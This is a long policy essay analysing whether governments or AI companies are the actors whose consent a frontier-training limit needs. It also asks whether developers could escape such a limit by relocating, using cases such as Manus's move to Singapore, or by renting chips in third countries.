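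Even if governments are the likelier holdouts, they might still be the right actors to count. If each of the five American developers had a 30 percent chance of refusing a binding limit, then by the earlier break-even calculation, relying on their government's consent would still be safer unless its own chance of refusal exceeded 83 percent. The present administration's chance may well be higher than that. But the companies' greater willingness to accept a limit would then help little, because a government that wants a more powerful model can pay one of them to resume, or hire engineers and train the model itself. The military and economic motives that raise the estimated chance of a government refusing also make its consent more necessary.

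### The price of a veto

Under Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, every necessary member has a veto, and a government that knows it is indispensable can ask for something in return for its cooperation. Such demands can prevent an agreement that both sides would have preferred to none.

Suppose a limit is worth 10 to the United States and either 20 or 80 to China, and that American negotiators consider the two values equally likely. If they ask for a concession worth 20, China agrees in both cases and the United States gets 30 in total. If they ask for 80, China agrees only half the time, but the United States then gets 90, for an average of 45. Asking for 80 is therefore better for the United States, but half the time it leads to no agreement, even though a smaller demand would have left both countries better off.

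A country's demand depends on how much it wants the limit. If the limit were worth more than 40 to the United States, its negotiators would do better to ask for 20, because they would lose too much if talks broke down. Hard bargaining is therefore most likely to prevent a limit while governments are only mildly worried about AI.

China and the United States each want many things from the other. At the Shenzhen meeting, for example, Xi also urged the American side to "do the right thing" on Taiwan. Some concessions may be unavailable. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", which would rule out offering chips in exchange for China's consent.

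A voluntary agreement among eight developers would give each of them a veto, although a company has less to demand than a great power and competition law limits what it may arrange with its rivals. Moving the decision to two governments leaves fewer vetoes, but more is at stake in each. That is a good reason to assign each government a higher probability of refusal, but not to go back to counting companies.

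### Companies that influence their governments

In an essay published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Segal calls the leading laboratories "powerful geopolitical actors in their own right". The laboratories understand their models better than regulators do, so governments depend on them even to know what officials are regulating. They also have far more money for the work. The US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on nondefense AI research and development in fiscal year 2025, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Segal adds that the laboratories could set safety standards that preempt government rules, or cut off a weaker state's access to their models during a dispute.

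In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at MIRI, expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, as they already do against milder rules. Barnett thinks the companies' leaders tend to be the people who believe most in the benefits of advanced AI, and that they stand to gain enormously from building it. The companies could also use their own models to sway public opinion. Investors who have paid for data centers on the assumption that progress will continue would have reason to support the companies.

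If this influence were strong enough, counting by government would lose its advantage. In the earlier example, five companies each refuse 10 percent of the time. If any one of them could make its government refuse, the government would refuse 41 percent of the time, and asking the government would be no better than asking the companies. If the government refused only when at least three of the five objected, it would refuse less than 1 percent of the time. So counting by government loses its advantage only if one company can block a decision, or if a few companies that usually want the same thing can block it together.

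The evidence from Washington is mixed. Business Standard reports that Jensen Huang had unusual influence over White House policy on China and AI while he ran Nvidia. Nvidia is not a frontier-capable developer, so a count of developers leaves out a company whose agreement a restraint might need. But the heads of three developers asked for slower progress in September and did not get it. In November, after Huang had left Nvidia, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Nvidia's foreign business. The companies seem to have had more success when they asked for something the president already wanted, which is a weaker power than a veto.

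Segal sees the party in command in China, so there is less reason to expect a corporate veto there, even though technology companies and the state do not always share the same interests. Beijing's refusal to admit most of the H200 chips fits that view. A Chinese refusal would most likely come from the government.

### Secret state projects and the nuclear precedent

A government could also sign a restraint agreement, impose it on its companies and still train a larger model in a classified program. Barnett points out that states that refuse to admit inspectors to military data centers may also refuse to open secret research programs. Suspicion alone would be damaging, because other governments would need to confirm that no such program existed. States that expect a ban might stockpile chips to keep some unmonitored.

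A government AI project would be hard to keep secret at first. So few researchers can advance frontier AI that rival intelligence services might notice if several of them disappeared into a secret project. Secrecy would become easier as AI systems took over more of the research.

Suppose two governments each have a 90 percent chance of accepting a limit and, if they accept, a 90 percent chance of keeping to it. The chance that both accept is 81 percent, but the chance that both accept and comply is only 66 percent. An agreement among companies would be just as vulnerable to secret state projects, and it would give nobody the right to inspect a military base. Secret projects therefore lower the estimated chance that any restraint holds, but they are not a reason to count companies instead of governments.

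A worse problem arises if governments can't check each other at all, since each would then have good reason to refuse from the start. In response, Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust. The treaties show that rivals can open some of their most sensitive sites when they fear the alternative more. Barnett doubts that today's leaders would accept anything similar for AI, but thinks they might if they came to believe it was necessary to avoid a race to catastrophe. Satellite images, supply records and data on power infrastructure could replace some physical inspections.

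The nuclear example also has limits. The two countries first accepted regular inspections of each other's missile sites under a treaty signed in 1987, more than forty years after the first atomic bomb. Inspectors counted missiles and launchers, which are large and slow to build, and both sides kept thousands of warheads. The weights of a leading open model take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and Barnett considers it an unsolved problem to prove that someone has deleted every copy. Inspectors would have to prevent the training run, because they could not reliably find the model afterwards. The nuclear inspections also stopped in 2020, and New START, the last treaty that provided for them, expired in February 2026.

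### Whether the refusals will last

The American position could change before the Chinese one. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Johnson, who rejected a moratorium, will no longer be Speaker. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says strong AI legislation is much more likely than before but would still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses.

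Congress also cannot negotiate with Beijing on the president's behalf, so the election does more to improve the chances of a domestic law than of an international limit. Amodei proposes a domestic law that would let the government block a training run that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. With that power, a future president who reached an agreement with China could enforce much of it immediately.

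Under Lifland's plan, the United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, without waiting for China to agree, to gain time and show that it was serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. This would test whether China's refusal to slow down depends on America's, which public statements cannot establish. But it requires the US government, which now says it will not slow down, to move first.

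Barnett classes company influence and the refusal of inspections as reversible, but better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model are almost impossible to undo. A government that refuses inspections in 2026 can accept them in 2029, but by then a training run small enough to hide might produce a model that the government's restraint was supposed to prevent.

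## Whether firms can move out of reach

In the earlier calculation, giving each firm a 2 percent chance of escaping its government lowered the odds of a restraint holding from 66 percent to 44 percent. The real chance depends on what a developer would have to take with it and which laws would still apply in its new country.

### The parts of a developer

A developer can move its legal seat, owners, staff, model weights and data centers separately. The costs and times below are rough judgments for a frontier-capable developer.

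| Part | Main cost | Time | Law that still applies after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Legal fees and exit taxes | Months | Home-state tax, export and security laws that disregard the new address |
| Owners | Finding a buyer with enough money | Months to more than a year | Investment screening in the old home state and often in the buyer's |
| Staff | Pay, visas and the loss of those who won't go | Months | Duties on citizens, trade-secret law, exit bans |
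| Weights | Almost nothing | Hours | Trade-secret law, and export controls if they cover weights |
| Data centers | Billions of dollars | Four months at the very fastest, usually years | The host state's law, and export controls on the chips |

A firm can easily move its legal seat, but doing so gives little protection. Singapore requires a foreign company that transfers its registration there to meet minimum levels of business activity, such as assets, revenue or employment. It does not ask why the company is moving, according to the trade minister's answer to parliament (Gan, 2026, *Written reply to PQ on trend of foreign technology companies re-domiciling*). But the old home country may disregard the move. American tax law, for instance, still treats a company that reincorporates abroad as American if its former shareholders keep at least 80 percent of it and it does little business in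 the new country.

Weights are the easiest part to move. A terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection, and an employee with the right access could send it alone. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Commerce Department stopped enforcing it that May and had issued no replacement by early June 2026, according to *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026).

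A developer that escapes with its weights can run its existing model, but it needs a large cluster to train a better one. At the 2025 chip price that Scher and colleagues give, replacing the compute that Anthropic used at the end of that year would cost about $37 billion, not counting buildings or power plants. Newer chips would reduce this cost somewhat. The developer could also rent chips abroad without moving, which raises separate problems of control.

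### Manus in Singapore

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. The startup behind it, Butterfly Effect, began in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought Manus in December for about $2 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that Manus was to close its Chinese operations after the sale, and that Chinese authorities quickly promised a review, noting that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology.

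In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country, according to Financial Times sources cited in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). China's foreign ministry said it had no information about such a ban, as Caixin Global's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026) reports.

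On April 27 the NDRC prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw from it. The one-sentence order did not name Meta, according to ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* reports that Beijing had never publicly used this review mechanism before. The law firm O’Melveny noted that the order referred to the Manus "project" instead of a legal entity, as if to disregard where the company had registered its parts.

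The mechanism dates from 2021 and covers foreign investments that may affect China's national security. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, explains that an investor can have "control" with less than half the shares if it can influence decisions about business, staff or technology. Regulators may also order the parties to undo a completed deal. The Manus order gave no reasons, but Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, infers that regulators disregarded Manus's Singapore address because the company's founders, engineers and core technology came from China.

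Meta complied, and by June it had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to wind the product down (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). The original investors then planned a $2 billion buyback, and Manus considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China (The Business Times, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta*, 2026). People close to the company said that Tencent, ZhenFund and HongShan, formerly Sequoia China, bought the shares for that price (Caixin, *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus*, 2026). On September 1, Manus became independent again, with its founders back in charge (Caixin, *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵*, 2026). By October, Yu was describing Manus's attempt to find opportunities outside China as a failure (*Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset*, 2026).

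The NDRC had no power to enforce its order in Singapore or California, but two of the founders were within its reach, if the reports of an exit ban are right. Meta also had revenue at risk in China. Its social networks are unavailable there, but Chinese companies advertising to foreign customers brought it about $18 billion in 2024, roughly 11 percent of its total revenue. Neither government nor company has said which of these mattered more.

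Singapore did not defend its new company, Manus. According to Caixin Global's *Singapore Says China Didn’t Violate Local Laws by Blocking the Meta-Manus Deal* (2026), Chee Hong Tat, the national development minister, said in July that China had broken no local law and that Singapore respected both countries' security concerns, meaning those of China and the United States. Singapore had little reason to do more. Andre Low, an opposition member of parliament, had already complained that Manus took advantage of the country's business environment and then cast it aside.

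The case is strong evidence that a home state can undo a move it cares about, even after a sale to one of the world's richest companies. But Manus was not a frontier-capable developer. It built its agent on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, and had no large training cluster. China also took no public action in the six months between the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta. Beijing stopped an American company's purchase of Chinese technology, and it might have let an independent Manus stay in Singapore.

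### How China closed the route

On June 1, about a month after the Manus order, China published new rules on outbound investment, which took effect on July 1. Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion* gives an unofficial translation. Article 13 forbids investors from transferring restricted technology abroad without permission, including by sending engineers to work overseas, training people there or giving technical help remotely. Article 15 sets up security reviews for overseas investments and for later sales of the assets. Some observers suspect that the Manus case helped speed up the rules, though no company is named in them.

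China's earlier rules dealt mainly with formal transfers, such as licenses and patent assignments. They didn't explicitly regulate moving a team of engineers, according to Morrison Foerster's *China's ODI Rules Just Changed* (2026). The new rules also cover investments by individuals who live in China, so a founder can no longer avoid them by investing personally. Regulators can treat a series of steps as a single arrangement, such as when a firm moves its headquarters first and raises foreign money later.

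The fines are small, at 0.1 to 1 percent of the investment, or at most $20 million for a deal the size of Manus. Regulators' power to force a sale matters much more, and they can also ban an investor from investing abroad for up to three years. But when the law firm wrote, the government had not yet issued detailed rules on individuals or security reviews, and it was unclear whether officials would reopen old deals. The same regulation lets Beijing punish foreign firms whose home countries restrict Chinese investment, according to a Reuters report in The Financial Express.

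China also requires leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before they travel abroad, according to Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). In September officials extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. An executive whose family stays behind is less likely to defect. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that Beijing plans to apply the restrictions to more people.

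Pandey (2026) reports in *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans* that on September 15, China introduced general rules allowing exit bans on citizens who threaten its industrial or technological security or break its technology export rules. The rules also cover Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies, according to RYT9's Thai summary of Kyodo's reporting, *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง ขู่ระงับพลเมืองออกนอกประเทศสกัดเทคโนโลยีรั่วไหล*. It was still unclear how strictly officials would apply them.

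The remaining option is to leave early. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told the Financial Times (*Will Chinese companies still move to Singapore after Manus crackdown?*) that founders who want to avoid attention should leave "when you are not as visible or successful". Some companies are splitting themselves up instead. The AI startup MiroMind stopped its services in China and moved some staff to Singapore after the Manus affair, according to the South China Morning Post (2026).

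A founder who moves abroad before building anything valuable would need years, and far more chips and money, to turn the startup into a frontier-capable developer. Other governments would have time to notice. But if the startup succeeded, its new country would become a home state that a count based on today's developers had left out.

### The American rule on parent companies

Since November 17, 2023, the United States has required a license to export advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company receives the chips. Without this rule, a Chinese cloud company could have bought Nvidia processors through a subsidiary in a country where such exports needed no license.

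The rule's legal basis later became unclear. At first, exporters broke it only if they knew who the buyer was. The Commerce Department then moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into the AI Diffusion Rule. After the department stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether Chinese subsidiaries abroad still needed licenses.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on May 31, confirms that the license requirement covers sales to companies with Chinese parents. Because the requirement predates the Diffusion Rule, the promise not to enforce that rule doesn't cover these sales. The requirement's new legal basis is also stricter. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, the bureau can now penalize exporters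 who did not know that a buyer had a Chinese parent.

Sellers therefore have to investigate who owns their customers. "Bona fide operators" of data centers that already have the chips may keep using and servicing them until further notice, though Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that the guidance does not define the term.

The American test differs from the one China applied to Manus. After the sale, Manus had a Singapore headquarters and a Californian parent, so on its face the American rule would have treated it as non-Chinese. Beijing still considered it Chinese because of where its people and technology came from. A new company that Chinese founders set up in Singapore with local owners could also avoid the American rule but might still fall under Beijing's.

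A restraint that applied only to developers whose parent company is headquartered in the country would have the same gap, because a developer could escape it by selling itself to a foreign buyer. The restraint would also need a test based on where the technology originated, and the government would need the power to stop the sale. The United States already reviews foreign purchases of American companies through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), and can block them on security grounds.

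The 2023 rule only controls chip sales to foreign companies, but American law can also bind a foreign subsidiary directly. US sanctions on Cuba and Iran apply to foreign companies that Americans own or control. Congress could extend a limit on training in the same way, but it would have to say so clearly, because American courts presume that a law applies only within the United States.

### Duties on citizens and access to customers

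A state can also regulate its citizens wherever they live. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a license, even if no American goods were involved. ASML responded by telling its American employees to stop serving customers in China. A similar rule could bar Americans from working in any country on a training run above the limit.

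Such duties are hard to enforce against someone who never comes home, but few people want to stay out of their own country and every other country that might extradite them. Virgil Griffith, an American cryptocurrency researcher, gave a talk on cryptocurrency in North Korea in 2019, and a US court later sentenced him to more than five years in prison for conspiring to violate sanctions. Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at the request of the United States in 2018 and kept her on bail for almost three years. China detained two Canadians days after her arrest, which shows that a third country may face retaliation for cooperating.

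The United States has weaker powers than China to stop people from leaving. Americans have a constitutional right to travel, although the Supreme Court ruled in 1981 that the government may revoke the passport of someone whose activities abroad seriously damage national security. A general ban on foreign travel by AI engineers would probably face an immediate challenge in court.

A country can regulate companies that have no staff or offices there by setting conditions on access to its customers. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer in the world that offers its model in the EU, and allows fines of up to 3 percent of the developer's worldwide revenue. A developer that moved to a non-party would still have to follow the rules or give up its European customers. This works best against companies that depend on sales and worst against projects backed by a government or a rich patron.

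### Bitcoin miners after the Chinese ban

Bitcoin mining shows that a large computing industry can move quickly. Miners use computers to compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner earns new coins. China's government called for a crackdown on mining in May 2021, and provinces closed mines over the following weeks. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research institute, estimated each country's share of the computing power used for mining.

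| | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

The world's mining power fell by about half between May and early July and recovered by the end of the year. Some miners shipped their machines abroad, while American companies expanded with new ones.

The zero for China was almost certainly wrong. The Cambridge estimates rely on the internet addresses of miners who work through certain mining pools, groups that share their earnings. China's estimated share jumped from zero to about 22 percent in September, faster than anyone could have rebuilt the mines. The researchers concluded that many Chinese miners had probably never stopped, and had hidden behind foreign internet connections until they felt safe enough to use domestic ones. With the machines of the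 time, a fifth of the network needed roughly a gigawatt of electricity or more. Hashrate Index, a company that tracks mining, still put China at about 14 percent in October 2025.

A state with strong police and control of its own power grid therefore missed a great deal of forbidden computing. But mining is much easier to hide than frontier training. A mining machine is the size of a shoebox, draws about 3 kilowatts and needs only a slow internet connection. An owner can put a hundred machines in one warehouse and a hundred more in another province without losing anything. If the power fails, mining stops and can resume later.

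Frontier training needs tens of thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, usually at one site or a few. By the earlier figures, 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts without cooling, enough to power more than 20,000 mining machines. The cluster also needs specialists to run it. A developer has to win the trust of investors and customers, while a miner can sell coins anonymously. Covert mining is therefore a better guide to small training runs, or to running copies of a finished model, than to frontier training.

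The aims also differed. China wanted mining to leave the country and made little effort to stop Chinese miners from continuing in Texas or Kazakhstan, which had no agreement with China to keep them out. A government enforcing an AI restraint would care what its developers did abroad and would press their host countries to stop them.

Kazakhstan turned against the cryptocurrency miners even without foreign pressure. They strained its power grid, and in January 2022 the grid operator cut them off during a shortage. A country that welcomes a computing industry for its money can change its mind within a year, and an AI developer with billions of dollars invested in one data center can't move as easily as miners, who can load their machines onto a truck.

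### Threats to leave

AI companies have threatened to leave over much milder rules than a limit on training. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. The EU adopted the law in 2024. By then OpenAI had an office in Dublin, and it later opened others in Europe.

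OpenAI gave a similar warning in California when it opposed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of large models, partly on the grounds that it would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The sponsor replied that the bill would apply to companies doing business in California wherever they had their headquarters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a weaker law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta stayed in the state.

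In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if officials blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied planning to leave. The state's attorney general then allowed the restructuring in return for several commitments, including one to stay in California. A threat to leave can therefore have some bargaining value even if the firm never acts on it.

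Companies do sometimes withdraw a product or relocate. Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada since August 2023 to avoid paying publishers under a new law. In 2024 it withheld some of its AI models from the EU, citing uncertain regulation. Elon Musk moved the headquarters of SpaceX and X from California to Texas after objecting to a state law on schools.

None of these cases involved a frontier-capable developer leaving its home country. Meta loses little by giving up Canadian news, and a company that moves from California to Texas keeps the same federal government, export controls and investors. A limit on training would threaten the developers' main business, giving them a stronger motive to avoid it than any of these laws did. Their past behavior therefore probably understates how hard they would try to avoid the limit, though it probably doesn't understate how difficult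 that would be.

### Researchers who move to non-parties

Individual researchers can leave more easily than companies, and a few of them can take a lot of knowledge with them. Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch contractor to the uranium company Urenco in the early 1970s. He returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and built up its enrichment program, and the country tested nuclear weapons in 1998. A Dutch court convicted him in absentia in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the summons had never reached him.

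A closer case is Liang Mong-song, a senior engineer who left the chipmaker TSMC in 2009 and later joined Samsung. Taiwan's courts barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, but they ruled after much of the damage to TSMC was done. In 2017 Liang joined SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, and helped it make much more advanced chips. SMIC still could not buy EUV machines, and it has remained years behind TSMC.

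Both men needed a state or a large company to pay for factories and equipment. An AI researcher needs a computing cluster, so the danger depends on how much training compute the restraint allows. If the limit were near today's frontier, a team of defectors would need several billion dollars and a host that could buy restricted chips. If it were the 10²⁴ operations in the MIRI draft, 1,000 H100s would be enough. A wealthy non-party could offer a dozen researchers that many chips from an existing data center, and their knowledge of better algorithms would let them do more with those chips.

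### Data centers at sea and in orbit

International law leaves few places where people could put computers outside every government's authority, as some hope to do. A ship on the high seas is under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, and any country's navy may board a ship that has no flag. A coastal state generally has jurisdiction over fixed platforms within 200 nautical miles of its land.

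In 2000, a company called HavenCo opened a data center on Sealand, an old gun platform off the English coast whose owners claim it is a country, and promised customers freedom from almost all regulation. Few customers came, the founders fell out, and the business closed in 2008. Britain had extended its territorial sea past the platform in 1987 and could have acted against the company, but it never needed to.

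An AI cluster would be much harder to run at sea. 100,000 H100 chips would use about as much electricity as all the engines on one of the largest cruise ships can generate. The ship would need regular fuel deliveries, spare parts and a data connection, all of which other states could cut off. Its owners and crew would also keep their nationalities. A non-party could register the ship and refuse to inspect it, but if it had a small navy, it could do little to stop states with larger navies from seizing the ship.

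Companies are more serious about space, where some orbits get nearly constant sunlight. In November 2025 the startup Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 chip, which it used to train a very small language model. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to put up to a million data-center satellites into orbit, which it needed because American law covers its satellites.

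Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers an object keeps jurisdiction over it in space. States must also authorize and supervise what their companies do there. A satellite can be registered only by a state that launches it, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. A company in a non-party could therefore have its own government register an orbiting cluster, but it would still need a rocket. The United States and China account for most of the world's launches, and the United States reviews what American rockets carry. A developer that moved into orbit would probably depend more on the two home states than it would if it stayed on the ground.

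### Which developers could leave, and for where

Google, Meta and Alibaba are the least likely to move. Their AI laboratories depend on much larger businesses with customers, data centers and tens of thousands of employees in their home countries. SpaceXAI belongs to a rocket company that depends on American launch licenses and government contracts. DeepSeek is smaller, but its best engineers need permission to travel abroad. ByteDance has more foreign business than the other Chinese developers and already occupies several floors of a Singapore office tower, but it earns most of its revenue in China.

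OpenAI and Anthropic could most plausibly leave the United States, because they own few data centers and much of their value lies in their staff and model weights. They would still have to replace the American cloud companies that house most of their compute. CFIUS could block a foreign buyer, and Congress could forbid American staff to continue the work abroad. If enough employees left anyway, the result would look more like a new company than a relocated one.

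The United Arab Emirates would be an obvious destination. It has money and energy, and OpenAI has been planning a one-gigawatt data center there with the local company G42. But the country depends on the United States for both defense and chips. Singapore has shown with Manus that it will not take sides against a large trading partner. Britain, France and Canada have research talent, but all three are American allies and would probably be among the first states Washington asked to join.

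India could resist longer. The United States imposed sanctions after India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, but lifted most of them within about three years. In 2008 it helped India gain access to civilian nuclear trade without joining the NPT. India would still have to import nearly all its AI chips. Russia has been even more willing to defy sanctions, but it has far less compute and would struggle to attract American researchers.

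The United States and China are each the country best able to shelter firms from the other's government. If only the United States adopted a restraint, China could take in American researchers or model weights and ignore the protests, and the United States could do the same if only China acted. If both took part, a developer would have to choose among countries that need at least one of them for chips, trade or protection. The chance that a firm escapes by moving therefore depends heavily on whether both governments consent, and it was a mistake to treat escape and consent as separate in the earlier arithmetic.

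If both governments enforce the limit, even a 2 percent chance of moving may be too high an estimate for each of the eight known frontier-capable developers. At 2 percent each, there is an 85 percent chance that none of them moves. A low limit would also affect many smaller companies, which have fewer ties keeping them where they are. If fifty startups could break the limit and each had the same 2 percent chance of moving, the chance that none did would be only 36 percent.

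## Whether rented chips abroad escape control

A developer can train a model in another country without moving there by using a cluster over a network, usually one rented from a cloud provider. This remote access avoids most of the difficulties that make relocation unlikely, because a rental is an ordinary business contract and the company's shares, staff and headquarters stay where they are.

### How a run on rented chips works

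The developer, or a subsidiary with a less familiar name, rents chips from a provider abroad for some weeks or months and sends its training data to the site. For a language model, the data are mostly text, which takes up little space. Fifteen trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about as many as DeepSeek used for V3, fill roughly 60 terabytes, which a ten-gigabit connection can carry in about 13 hours. Engineers in the developer's home country log in, start the run, monitor it and restart it when chips fail. At the end they download the weights, which takes a few hours, and the provider can rent the chips to someone else.

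Training works well on distant chips because it needs fast connections between the chips, not to the engineers who control them. Serving users is harder from a distance because people want quick answers and Chinese law restricts sending their personal data abroad. A Chinese developer therefore has good reasons to train abroad and answer its users from chips at home.

Some companies carry their data abroad by hand instead of sending it over a network. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives of training data. Their company had rented about 300 servers there with Nvidia chips, and the engineers planned to bring the finished model home.

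Renting also makes it much cheaper to break a low limit. The thousand H100s that could exceed the MIRI draft's limit in 12 days cost about $31 million to buy in 2025. Renting them for the same run at around $2 per chip per hour would cost less than $600,000, if a provider agreed to such a short contract. A much larger run would be harder to hide. Renting 200,000 chips for two months at the same rate would cost almost $580 million, and few providers could spare that many without building a new site for the customer.

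### Why rules on shipments missed it

Export controls traditionally apply when goods, software or technology cross a border or change hands. If a Singapore company buys Nvidia servers and installs them in Malaysia, regulators have an export to check, but a Chinese developer can later log in to those servers without the chips being moved.

In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley explains why export controls did not cover rented chips. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. A data center in a third country could therefore legally rent chips to a customer that no one could legally ship them to. The 2023 license rule based on a buyer's headquarters stopped foreign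 subsidiaries of Chinese companies from buying the chips, but not from renting chips that someone else had bought.

A partial exception came in May 2025, when the bureau warned that suppliers could need a license if they knew a Chinese customer would train a model for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A supplier would rarely know that about a general-purpose model.

A treaty could easily repeat the mistake if its members promised only to control chip exports and to limit training on their own territory. A developer working in a member state could then get around the limit by using chips in a non-party. To prevent this, the limit would have to cover anyone who orders or directs a training run from a member's territory, wherever the chips are.

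### One run and five governments

Suppose a laboratory in Beijing rents 10,000 Nvidia H100s in a Thai data center from a Singapore-based provider for a training run. Nvidia designed the chips in California and TSMC made them in Taiwan, so the governments of China, Thailand, Singapore, the United States and Taiwan all have some power over the run.

| Government | How it could stop the run | What it could see |
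|---|---|---|
| China | Order the managers to stop, or block their payments abroad | The laboratory's staff, spending and finished model |
| Thailand | Cut the power, or search and close the building | Construction, imports and electricity use, but probably not the customer |
| Singapore | Order the provider to end the contract, or prosecute it for fraud | The provider's contracts and accounts, though perhaps not who owns the customer |
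| United States | Require a license, blacklist the provider or refuse it more chips | Export records, license applications and intelligence |
| Taiwan | Refuse to export more processors | TSMC's production and shipments, but little about what happens to the chips afterwards |

China, Thailand and Singapore could each stop the run within a day if they knew about it and had suitable laws. The United States cannot switch off an ordinary H100 in Thailand, so it would have to frighten the provider into ending the contract, which may work well if the provider hopes to keep buying from Nvidia. Taiwan also has power over the run, but it would take effect slowly because the laboratory already has the processors it needs.

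No government sees the whole arrangement. Thai officials can tell that a building draws about 14 megawatts, but they can't tell from a monthly electricity bill whether a Chinese AI developer or a large bank is using it. The provider knows the most, including who pays, how many chips are busy and whether they are all working on the same job. Governments that want to know about a run therefore mostly have to ask a company that profits from it.

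Governments can also be slow to act on what they know. By October 2025, American and Singaporean authorities were publicly known to be investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips. The United States didn't blacklist the company until November 2026, and a developer could finish several large training runs in those 13 months.

### What Chinese developers have done abroad

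The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the Chinese companies training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centers. DeepSeek was an exception because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips in China. Chinese companies had been moving more of their training abroad since Washington restricted sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, in April 2025. The reports give less detail about how many chips any single developer used, and readers would need that number to judge whether rented clusters could support a frontier training run.

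Contracted data center capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, has risen from under 400 megawatts to over 2.3 gigawatts. If all of it were used for AI chips, it could power about 1.6 million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling and other equipment. That is not far below the estimate for all of China at the end of 2025. The real number is certainly much lower, because some of the capacity is still under construction and Johor also serves American companies and ordinary cloud customers.

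National figures are even less reliable as a guide to chips in use. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November that the country's 117 data centers had a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. That is more than the peak demand of all of peninsular Malaysia in recent years, so a large part of it must be future capacity. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators may reserve far more electricity than they need to lock in the price, with half of it intended for Chinese clients.

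Individual cases give better evidence of who uses the chips, though much of it is still allegation. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. The New York Times found that Speedmatrix, a related company, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). Alibaba is a frontier-capable developer, so this case is close to the invented one, with Malaysia in place of Thailand.

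### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot AI of using advanced American chips in Thailand for its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot has also reportedly approached data centers in Europe.

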